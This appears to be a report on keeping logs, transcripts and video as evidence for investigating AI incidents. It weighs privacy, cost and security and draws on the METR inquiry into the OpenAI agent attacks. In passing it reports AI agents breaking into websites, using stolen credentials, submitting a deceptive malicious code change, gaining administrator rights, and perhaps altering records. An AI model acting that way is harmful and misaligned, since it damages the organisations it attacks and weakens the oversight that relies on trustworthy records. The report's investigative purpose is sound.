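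Contracts can fill part of the gap. If the warehouse's owner has a contract with each of the three companies, but they have none with one another, only the owner can demand that all three stop deleting records. A useful clause would specify which records it covers and how quickly deletion must stop, and require the model's developer to keep the key to any encrypted reasoning. It should also let the owner or any of the companies trigger a hold on deletion, since the manufacturer may notice a brake fault before the owner does.

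The victim of an intrusion may have no such contract. Hugging Face happened to have OpenAI as a customer, but an agent can break into any website it can reach. Without a contract, the developer's notice has to serve as a hold request. It should give the exact time in UTC, the addresses and page names involved, and a plain request to stop deleting logs from that period.

It should also go to someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and started on the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. If the logs had been about to expire, they could have been lost during such delays.

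Australia may make companies report sooner. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that immediate reporting will become mandatory. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says only that officials must consider a reporting duty, with no rule or start date yet. The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), supports EconoTimes' account because it begins with "consider".

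A 72-hour deadline counted from August 12 would have given Services Australia its warning by August 15, day 57, three days before a 60-day log ran out. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make discovery any faster. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and he credited new real-time monitoring. If this was the New South Wales break-in that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, the agents had got in in June, and the 48 hours must have started when OpenAI found out. By then, the state's logs of the break-in would have been more than three months old.

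### What outside investigators were allowed to see

Even if every record survives, outsiders may depend on the company under investigation for access. The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI on the Hugging Face inquiry, it published its own view of what such an inquiry should cover, and the agreement was much narrower.

Wijk and colleagues had seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Three of METR's own topics were left out:

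- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The period began a week after the Medicare intrusion and ended before agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had documented the Medicare case two weeks before the researchers published their report on August 26. Readers could not have learned of another break-in from the report, because the dates and the exclusion of similar incidents both kept that break-in out.

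The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They could not run the experimental model that had led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations of raw reasoning to 30, although the private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

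They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting researchers in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about how a report might affect future access.

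There is also a fair case for the arrangement. OpenAI was under no apparent obligation to let anyone in, and it handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own inquiry. OpenAI says its investigators also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. But a company's advisers have a client to satisfy, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

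METR wants companies to log all such incidents in future and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, METR thinks researchers need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also welcome ablation tests, in which engineers remove part of the training data and train again to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

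These proposals add to the list of records that must be kept. A hold that covers only logs would let a company retire the model, delete a training environment or overwrite the data from an early training run. The deletion rule applies to all three. If a company keeps its transcripts for a year but an experimental model for only a month after testing ends, investigators have a month to reproduce what the model did.

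### How transport investigators get their evidence

US transport investigations avoid several of these problems. After an aircraft accident, federal rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. This duty begins with the accident, so nobody has to identify the right company, find out where to send a request or wait for a court order.

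The NTSB then invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to join the investigation as parties. They supply records and engineers, because the agency can't employ an expert on every machine. But the NTSB decides what to investigate, can subpoena evidence, and writes the analysis and the finding of probable cause itself. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. No one can use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to withhold information. In the Tempe case, investigators relied on Uber's data much as Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's, but Uber did not decide what to investigate or edit the findings.

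The companies still know their own systems best, and a party facing expensive lawsuits may steer investigators towards someone else's mistake. Independent records, such as the data from the Volvo's own modules in the Tempe case, are the best protection against this.

In Australia, by contrast, the prime minister's department ran the rapid review with several agencies, including Services Australia. The government had promised to examine, among other things, Services Australia's failure to notice the intrusion. According to Bot Mutiny, the government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't compare the review's account with OpenAI's.

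The transport model would need some changes to work for AI agents. An air crash is hard to miss, but an agent's intrusion may look like ordinary web traffic, so an automatic hold on records could not begin until someone found the intrusion. There may also be too many cases. No agency could give more than 100 affected organisations the attention that the NTSB gave to one collision in Tempe. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies, so outsiders would struggle even to choose among them. An investigating body would have to see the whole list in confidence and pick the most serious cases. The companies would have to keep the records of the other cases too, since the seriousness of a case may become clear only months later.

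## What does joint retention cost in privacy?

Most of the records that a company keeps in case of an incident describe people who were not involved in one, and keeping the records longer exposes those people for longer. Linking the records adds another privacy risk, because records that identify nobody on their own may identify someone when combined.

### How three records identify one person

Suppose sixty warehouse workers share six tablets, which they can use to ask the company's agent about deliveries, shifts or anything else. They log in with a badge number, which the agent's operator replaces with a code before storing the transcript. One afternoon, somebody asks whether the company can dismiss a worker who misses shifts for dialysis.

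| Record | Entry | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14:02:10, user K41, question about dialysis and dismissal | One of sixty workers asked this |
| Network log | 14:02:10, tablet 5 contacts the agent | Someone used the tablet at bay 12 |
| Camera at bay 12 | 14:02, a woman types on tablet 5 | Who used the tablet, but not what she typed |

A manager with all three records can work out within minutes that K41 is the woman in the video and that she may be on dialysis. Because the operator always gives her the same code, the manager can also link her name to everything else K41 has asked in 90 days of stored transcripts.

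The methods that help investigators also make this easier. If the camera's clock might be ten minutes out and five people used tablet 5 around that time, the manager would have five candidates, but an accurate clock would narrow them to one. A trace identifier in both the transcript and the network log shows exactly which tablet sent each request.

People can be identified from a single log, too. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches, with numbers in place of users' names. New York Times reporters used one user's searches to find her, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Records of times and places can also identify people. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them.

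An agent's transcript may also contain information about people who never used the agent. If an agent reads fifty emails to answer one question, its transcript can include text from fifty correspondents. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. They add that a government or deployer could abuse this information, since a deployer's central position makes agents easier to monitor than people.

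### What European data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any person who could be identified, even if that takes other records. A transcript with a code instead of a name is therefore still personal data for an operator that can look up the code. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Joint retention can make the data personal for that recipient too, because someone who also gets the network log and the video has the means to identify people.

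Three of the GDPR's principles matter most for logs:

- Purpose limitation: a company must collect data for specified, legitimate purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the warehouse keeps transcripts to investigate accidents, a manager may not search them for workers who might need time off.
- Data minimisation: the company may process only the data that the purpose requires. An investigation of cart accidents needs the agent's instructions to the carts, but hardly the question about dialysis.
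- Storage limitation: the company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

France's data-protection authority, CNIL, applied these principles to logs in a 2021 recommendation. It generally advises keeping logs of who viewed or changed data for six months to a year, and accepts a longer period if the organisation can justify it. In its security guide, CNIL also gives the example that an employer may not use such logs to count the hours people work.

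This advice was written with entries such as "user 12 opened file 40 at 10:03" in mind. A transcript may contain the text of file 40 itself, so a company can't assume that CNIL would accept the same retention period for the transcript.

Joint retention conflicts most with privacy when it covers full transcripts, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to store by default. Under the GDPR, a company would have to show why it needs everyone's complete records to investigate incidents that will involve few of those people. Possible future usefulness is too vague to count as a specified purpose. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules may prevent companies from keeping or sharing some logs. They also point out that limiting who may see the evidence gives outsiders less chance to check the findings.

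Incident investigation can still be a valid purpose. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A company may also keep data because another law requires it, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems once its logging duty applies. People generally can't make a company delete data it needs for a legal claim.

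After an incident, a company can identify the event, the time and the systems involved, and keep only the relevant records. Keeping records before anyone knows of an incident is much harder to justify, but the discovery of the Medicare intrusion depended on such records. Those records came from OpenAI's own test, and tests usually involve far fewer private conversations than customer use. Developers can therefore keep test transcripts for a year or more with much less loss of privacy. There is still some loss, since one agent in the July attack fetched a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

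### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case shows how far a court may go to preserve evidence that users want deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI, partly because they believe people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They wanted chat logs for experts to study how ChatGPT pulled in news content and how often it attributed false statements to the Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

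OpenAI normally purges a deleted chat within 30 days. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said that it would. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

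The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements. Individuals and small firms therefore lost control over their deleted chats, while many large organisations kept it.

The news organisations feared that deletions would distort the evidence. In a second order, three days after the first, Wang (2025) repeated an example she had given in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks for the chats to be deleted. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced evidence of such behaviour, and that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were more than enough for a sample. It added that the theory did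 not apply to API customers, because they couldn't delete individual logs to hide anything. It also claimed that the news organisations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims.

A large sample of retained chats does not answer Wang's concern. Suppose users delete 10% of chats, and a copied article appears in one in 1,000 deleted chats but only one in 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is then about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the rate in the retained chats. Adding billions more retained chats would not reveal the difference. The court could have detected it without every deleted chat, because a random 100,000 of them would have contained about 100 copies in this example. OpenAI proposed a way to compare the two groups, and it says that Wang endorsed the idea on May 27 after the news organisations had refused it. The full order still stayed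 in force.

In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports.

The two sides later agreed to end the general duty as of September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep future logs from accounts linked to more than 80 listed web domains. An incident investigator should usually ask for a narrower hold like this one, because it affects only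 accounts that someone has a particular reason to examine.

OpenAI had to hand over 20 million consumer conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample came from a different period than the chats OpenAI had set aside under the order, so it probably included none of them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was not giving the preserved chats to anyone for the time being, so more than four months of preserved deletions had apparently yielded no evidence by then.

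*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts that OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million chat logs, but then wanted to hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI compared the difference to overhearing a whole private discussion instead of five seconds of it, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026). Stein rejected OpenAI's position in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he cited three protections: the limited number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order restricting how the recipients may use them.

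If OpenAI's figure of 99.994% held for this sample, at most 1,200 of the 20 million chats would be relevant to the claims. The experts need the rest to calculate how common copying is, but the people who wrote them have no part in the dispute. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* questions whether anonymisation can keep such chats private, and the AOL case supports that doubt. The protective order may matter more than anonymisation, since it also covers personal details that the software failed to remove.

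The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written articles, reports that later orders raised the total to more than 100 million logs, but this figure needs confirmation. The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI for deleting chat logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

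### What zero retention protects

The order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs. Zero-retention agreements mainly protect businesses and, indirectly, the patients or clients whose details they handle. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that OpenAI offers these agreements to eligible API customers who use its frontier models. The agreements cover only OpenAI's copy of the chats, so a customer may still record everything its own employees type.

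A no-logging agreement leaves an investigator without the developer's copy of the prompts, outputs and reasoning. If a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare site under such an agreement, OpenAI could have searched its old records and found nothing. The customer would be an unreliable source if it had ordered the break-in. The developer can still monitor requests as they arrive without storing them, but Chan and colleagues point out that this catches only problems the developer can recognise at the time. Some logs may also be kept despite the "no logging" label. In 2024 they noted that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

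A developer could reduce the loss of privacy by storing only the time of each run, the customer's identifier and a fingerprint of the transcript. An investigator could then check any transcript the customer provided against its fingerprint, but would have nothing to check if the customer had deleted its copy.

### Bystanders and trade secrets

People who walk past a delivery robot have no account with its owner and no setting to stop it from filming them. A hundred robots that each film for ten hours a day would record 1,000 hours of street video daily. If the fleet had twenty triggers a day and saved only 14 seconds around each, as the UN proposal for driverless vehicles would require, it would keep less than five minutes of that video.

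Blurring faces would protect the passers-by in those five minutes, but it could hide whether a pedestrian had seen the robot coming, and it would prevent a faithful rerun of the model. The owner could encrypt the originals for investigators and use blurred copies for everything else. Passers-by seldom know a recording exists, so a regulator or auditor would have to check that the owner deletes it on time.

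Reasoning records can contain secrets of both the customer and the model's developer. If a bank asks an agent to assess an unannounced takeover, the model may repeat the target's name and the price throughout its reasoning, so deleting the prompt would not remove the secret. The developer worries that a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw text when it launched its first reasoning model in 2024.

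Companies can protect both kinds of secret without deleting the record by letting investigators read it on site or under a confidentiality agreement. But the public then has to take more on trust, as readers of Wijk and colleagues' report did because OpenAI limited quotations.

### What each remedy costs an investigator

Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details, so anyone who steals the records learns less. But a filter that looks for names would leave the dialysis question in place. Redaction can also destroy a vital clue. If a hidden instruction makes an agent email files to a stranger, a filter that removes all email addresses also removes the destination. Like blurring, redaction also rules out an exact rerun. It is therefore better suited to copies that leave the company than to the original.

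With pseudonyms, an investigator can follow one person through the logs without knowing who it is. The operator creates each pseudonym by running a badge number and a secret key through a hash function, and a separate custodian holds the key. Without a key, the pseudonyms would give little protection, because anyone could hash all 10,000 possible four-digit badge numbers and look up the match.

The operator loses little evidence this way as long as the key survives. But because the code was permanent, the manager got K41's whole history. If the operator also put the date into the hash, each worker would get a new code every day, and the manager would have learned only one day's questions. An investigator without the key, however, could not tell that the same user had probed a system on ten different days.

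An operator can also encrypt each person's records with a separate key and delete that key when the records expire. This makes every copy unreadable, including old backups. A hash chain stays intact if its fingerprints cover the encrypted entries. Deleting the key also permanently destroys the evidence about that person, and a wrongdoer might ask for this, as Wang feared. A preservation hold can stop the deletion if it comes in time. Records that concern several people, such as an email thread, need a rule about whose key applies.

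Tiered access limits what people can see without deleting any records. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the level of detail, from summary statistics to named records, and the number of records someone may see. An outside adjudicator could decide when an investigator may see names. The warehouse investigator might get every cart command from 9:59 to 10:01 but none of the questions typed on the tablets.

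Narrow access can hide evidence, though, just as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face inquiry missed most of the relevant activity. The full records also still exist, so a thief may steal them or a court may order the company to hand them over.

The operator could instead save full transcripts only after a trigger, such as a safety alert, a complaint or a connection to an unapproved address. A temporary buffer would supply the hours just before the trigger. If an operator has a million runs a day and the trigger fires on one in a thousand, it keeps 1,000 transcripts and deletes the other 999,000, which protects nearly everyone's privacy.

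But if the trigger catches 80% of incidents, the other 20% leave no transcript, and the operator can't tell from the saved transcripts how many incidents it has missed. Keeping a random 1% of all runs would help it estimate that number, but it would also mean storing about 10,000 more transcripts a day, nearly all of ordinary use. Rare incidents might still not appear in the sample. In the Medicare case, the trigger would have preserved the transcript only if something had set it off in June.

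The warehouse could protect privacy differently for each type of record. Cart commands and the agent's tool calls reveal little about anyone's private life, so the companies could keep them for six months, identifying each worker by a code that changes daily. The operator could encrypt workers' questions with keys that expire after 30 days unless a trigger or a hold extends them, and the cameras could save only the moments around a collision or an emergency stop. If a worker reports on day 40 that the agent gave dangerous advice, that conversation will be unreadable. The company has to decide beforehand whether it can accept that.

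## What does joint retention cost in money and security?

An agent's transcripts cost very little to store and a robot's video costs much more, but searching either can cost more than storing it for years.

### How much space the records need

Suppose the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face inquiry average 5 million tokens each, at 4 bytes per token. They would take up 26 gigabytes (1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes), which fits on a cheap memory stick. The true average is not public, since Wijk and colleagues say only that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long.

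A robot with four cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second fills the same space in under three hours. Together, the cameras produce 2.5 megabytes a second, or 216 gigabytes a day.

Cloud companies charge more for storage that software can search immediately than for archives, which may take hours to return a file. Prices vary by provider and region, so the table uses assumed round figures of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for searchable storage and 0.1 cents for archives. The last row applies these prices to the 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI is searching in its review of old agent tests.

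| Records | Size | Searchable, per month | Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 transcripts | 26 GB | $0.52 | $0.03 |
| One robot's video, kept for 180 days | 38,880 GB | $778 | $39 |
| Twenty robots' video, kept for 180 days | 777,600 GB | $15,552 | $778 |
| OpenAI's data under review | 50,000,000 GB | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

Real bills would be higher, because providers often charge for retrieving files from an archive, and a service that indexes every word of a log usually costs far more than plain storage. Even so, the price of storage is a poor reason for a company to delete its agents' transcripts after a month, though storing recordings from a fleet of camera-equipped robots is a significant expense.

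### Why reading costs more than storing

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their six days of analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At the searchable price in the table, $400,000 would pay to store the transcripts for about 64,000 years.

The researchers had little choice but to pay for software to do the reading. At 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need about 160 years to read 6.5 billion tokens once. OpenAI eventually let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit, so a single pass through the text could take as little as 16 minutes. But an inquiry needs many passes, because each new question can require the software to reread the whole set.

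People then had to check the results. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow without the surrounding transcript. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but the inquiry could not have been done that way in the time they had.

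Good links between records save money here. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and a simple text search for the message board's address found 1,196 of them. Analysing 20,000 transcripts at $300 each would have cost $6 million.

The same applies to OpenAI's review, which uses about 7,000 specialised chips. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the review would cost $336,000 a day, so three days of searching would cost as much as a month of searchable storage.

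### The log that only some customers had

A customer can also lack evidence because its provider charges extra to record it. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate. According to the Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

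The State Department was the first victim to notice. It paid for a premium licence that included the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. Its analysts had used this log to learn which programs normally opened the department's mail, and had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to warn them of anything unusual. On June 16 the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

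CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later imitated the theft with its own login tokens. It concluded that the intruders must have left entries in MailItemsAccessed, so any victim with that log could in principle have found the intrusion.

The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft told it on June 23 that the intruders had taken its data on June 21, but audit logs Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on June 6. Microsoft switched on premium logging for the department, which could then see new activity but not the break-in. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries, so a preservation hold would not have helped.

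British victims did not have the log either, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft's first advice led the centre to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The centre's staff spent the first two days of their investigation collecting as many devices as they could, but the theory was wrong.

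Catching the intruders required analysing the log as well as paying for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, because it is so large, and that smaller organisations would find doing so difficult. The State Department based its rules on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes.

Microsoft's own records had a more serious gap. The intruders had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how they got the key, but had no logs that could settle the question. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained it.

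The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to the systems that hold such keys, and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Under this recommendation, Microsoft would have kept the oldest entries for the 2016 key, which it revoked in June 2023, for about nine years. Storing them would cost little because the entries are small. If a key system handled a million requests a day and logged 500 bytes for each, nine years of entries would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would cost $33 a month at the table's price for searchable storage.

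The Board wanted a minimum standard under which providers log all access to business data, including the providers' own access, and keep the logs for at least six months at no extra charge to customers. It also wanted the logs to show which tokens came from the same original login. The logs customers received in 2023 did not link tokens this way, which made the intruders' tokens hard to track.

### What Microsoft changed

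Microsoft had started to widen customers' access to its logs before the Board reported. Foley (2023), in *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*, dates the announcement to a week after the company disclosed the intrusion. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft also extended their default retention period from 90 days to 180.

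Microsoft began rolling out the longer retention period to customers in October 2023. In February 2024, CISA announced that the extra logs would be available to every federal civilian agency that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever licence the agency held.

Customers still pay for longer retention. Microsoft keeps the main email, file and login records of users with top-tier licences for a year by default, and sells an extension to ten years. If an intruder goes unnoticed for seven months, a top-tier customer may still have a record of the first break-in, while a standard customer that relies on the default will have lost it.

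### What could go wrong with a central store

Keeping more records for longer makes the place that holds them a more attractive target for attackers. The key stolen from Microsoft, combined with a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, could open essentially any mailbox on the service. A central store of AI records would carry a similar risk if one credential opened all of it. Transcripts can contain passwords and access keys that an agent has read or typed, so a thief could use them to break into the companies that supplied the records.

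Keeping records in separate stores can make a break-in more likely, but it limits how much each one exposes. Suppose three companies each keep their own records, and each store has an independent 2% chance of a break-in every year. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 6% a year, but the chance of break-ins at all three in the same year is about eight in a million. A single store with the same 2% chance would be broken into less often, but each break-in could expose all the records and the links between them. The average share of records exposed is 2% a year in both cases. The central store may, however, have better defences than a small supplier could afford.

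A central system can lose records without any intruder. On September 2, 2024, a fix to Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in one of the company's internal monitoring programs, which failed to upload some of the log data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* lists eight affected services, including Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which produces security alerts. Incomplete Entra logs also flowed into other Microsoft security products, so customers who checked these products' records against each other could have the same gap in all of them.

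Microsoft detected the problem on September 5. Two weeks later, it introduced a partial workaround, restarting the program or its server from time to time, but some of the data was permanently lost. In a notice quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft told customers that the bug had not interrupted any of their services. Customers therefore had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

Microsoft said it had informed all affected customers and that the fault was unrelated to any security compromise. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and had not heard from the company. If an intruder was active in a customer's systems during those weeks, the customer may never find out.

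### Can safeguards make a central store safe enough?

Supporters of a central store can answer much of this with three safeguards. The first is add-only access, which lets a robot or an agent's server add entries but not read, change or delete them. Some storage services also let an owner lock files until a set date, so that even an administrator can't remove them early. An intruder who takes over one robot could then send false entries to the store, but couldn't copy or erase anyone's records. These restrictions would not have prevented the loss in September 2024, because the missing entries never reached the store.

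An independent copy protects against that kind of fault only if it has its own route from the source. Suppose two stores each fail to receive a given day's entries 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both stores miss the same day once in 10,000 days. If both depend on the same upload program, a fault in that program leaves the same gap in both, however far apart they are. The machine that creates the entries can also keep them for a while after upload. To cover a fault as long as Microsoft's, it would need room for at least 17 days of entries. Storing that much is easy for text but hard for video.

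At the prices assumed above, keeping a second copy in archive storage adds 5% to the cost of the searchable original. The copy also gives thieves another target, so the company should encrypt it and keep the key elsewhere.

The third safeguard is to give the two copies different administrators with different credentials. Otherwise, an intruder who steals one administrator's password can delete both. The Hugging Face inquiry had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the package server, where the board was stored. They could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made its copy. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. If a separate administrator had kept hourly copies, they could have compared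 those with OpenAI's copy.

These safeguards cost more in staff time than in storage. A small supplier without a second administrator could pay an outside custodian to hold the copy. A central store should also encrypt each company's records with a different key, so that a stolen key exposes only one company's records. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended the same approach for the keys that sign login tokens.

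### Cheaper ways to keep records

Sampling saves the most storage but also loses the most evidence. A developer that keeps a random 1% of its agents' runs cuts its storage bill by 99%. But a single agent carried out the Medicare intrusion, so the developer would have had a 1% chance of keeping that transcript.

A sample is less likely to miss an incident entirely if many agents were involved. A 1% sample of transcripts would include about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the chance of including at least one is 99.9%. Investigators could learn from those seven transcripts that an attack had happened and why some agents had joined in. But they could hardly ever trace an idea from one agent to the next, because that requires both agents' transcripts, and the chance of having any particular pair is one in 10,000.

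A developer could instead keep only the runs that its software flags as unusual. This works for misconduct that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the July attack suggests what flagging can miss. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers at first took it for a stage in one of their projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when OpenAI gave them the larger set. It usually referred to an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

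Keeping only flagged runs also leaves investigators without ordinary runs for comparison. If every saved transcript from a test shows an agent trying to cheat, investigators can't tell whether nearly all agents cheated or only one in a thousand did.

Compression is safer for text because it can be lossless, meaning software can restore every character. Logs are repetitive, so they often shrink to a fraction of their size. Agent logs can be especially wasteful. Suppose each of an agent's 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the software sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, but a log that saves the full input each time contains about 5 million. A log that saves only what was new at each step is about fifty times smaller and loses nothing, as long as it also records any text that the software cut or summarised.

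Lossless compression saves little space on video, because cameras have usually compressed it already. To save much more, the owner has to reduce the picture quality or the number of frames. With too few frames, the video can miss a brief swerve, just as the cart's speed log can. Lower picture quality can hide a small obstacle on the floor, and an investigator then can't tell whether the cart's software should have detected it.

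Tiered storage keeps everything but moves older records to an archive. If the warehouse's twenty carts each had four cameras, keeping 30 days of video searchable and another 150 days in an archive would cost about $3,240 a month at the assumed prices, compared with $15,552 a month to keep all 180 days searchable. Tiering suits collision investigations because no recording is deleted early, and investigators know the date and can ask for a few files.

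Archival storage is less suitable for investigating a slow or hidden intrusion. Responders who need to know within an hour where an attacker has been can't wait half a day for archived records. An attack that nobody suspects may also stay undiscovered after its records leave searchable storage, because a company has to pay to retrieve and read them before it knows whether they contain evidence of an attack.
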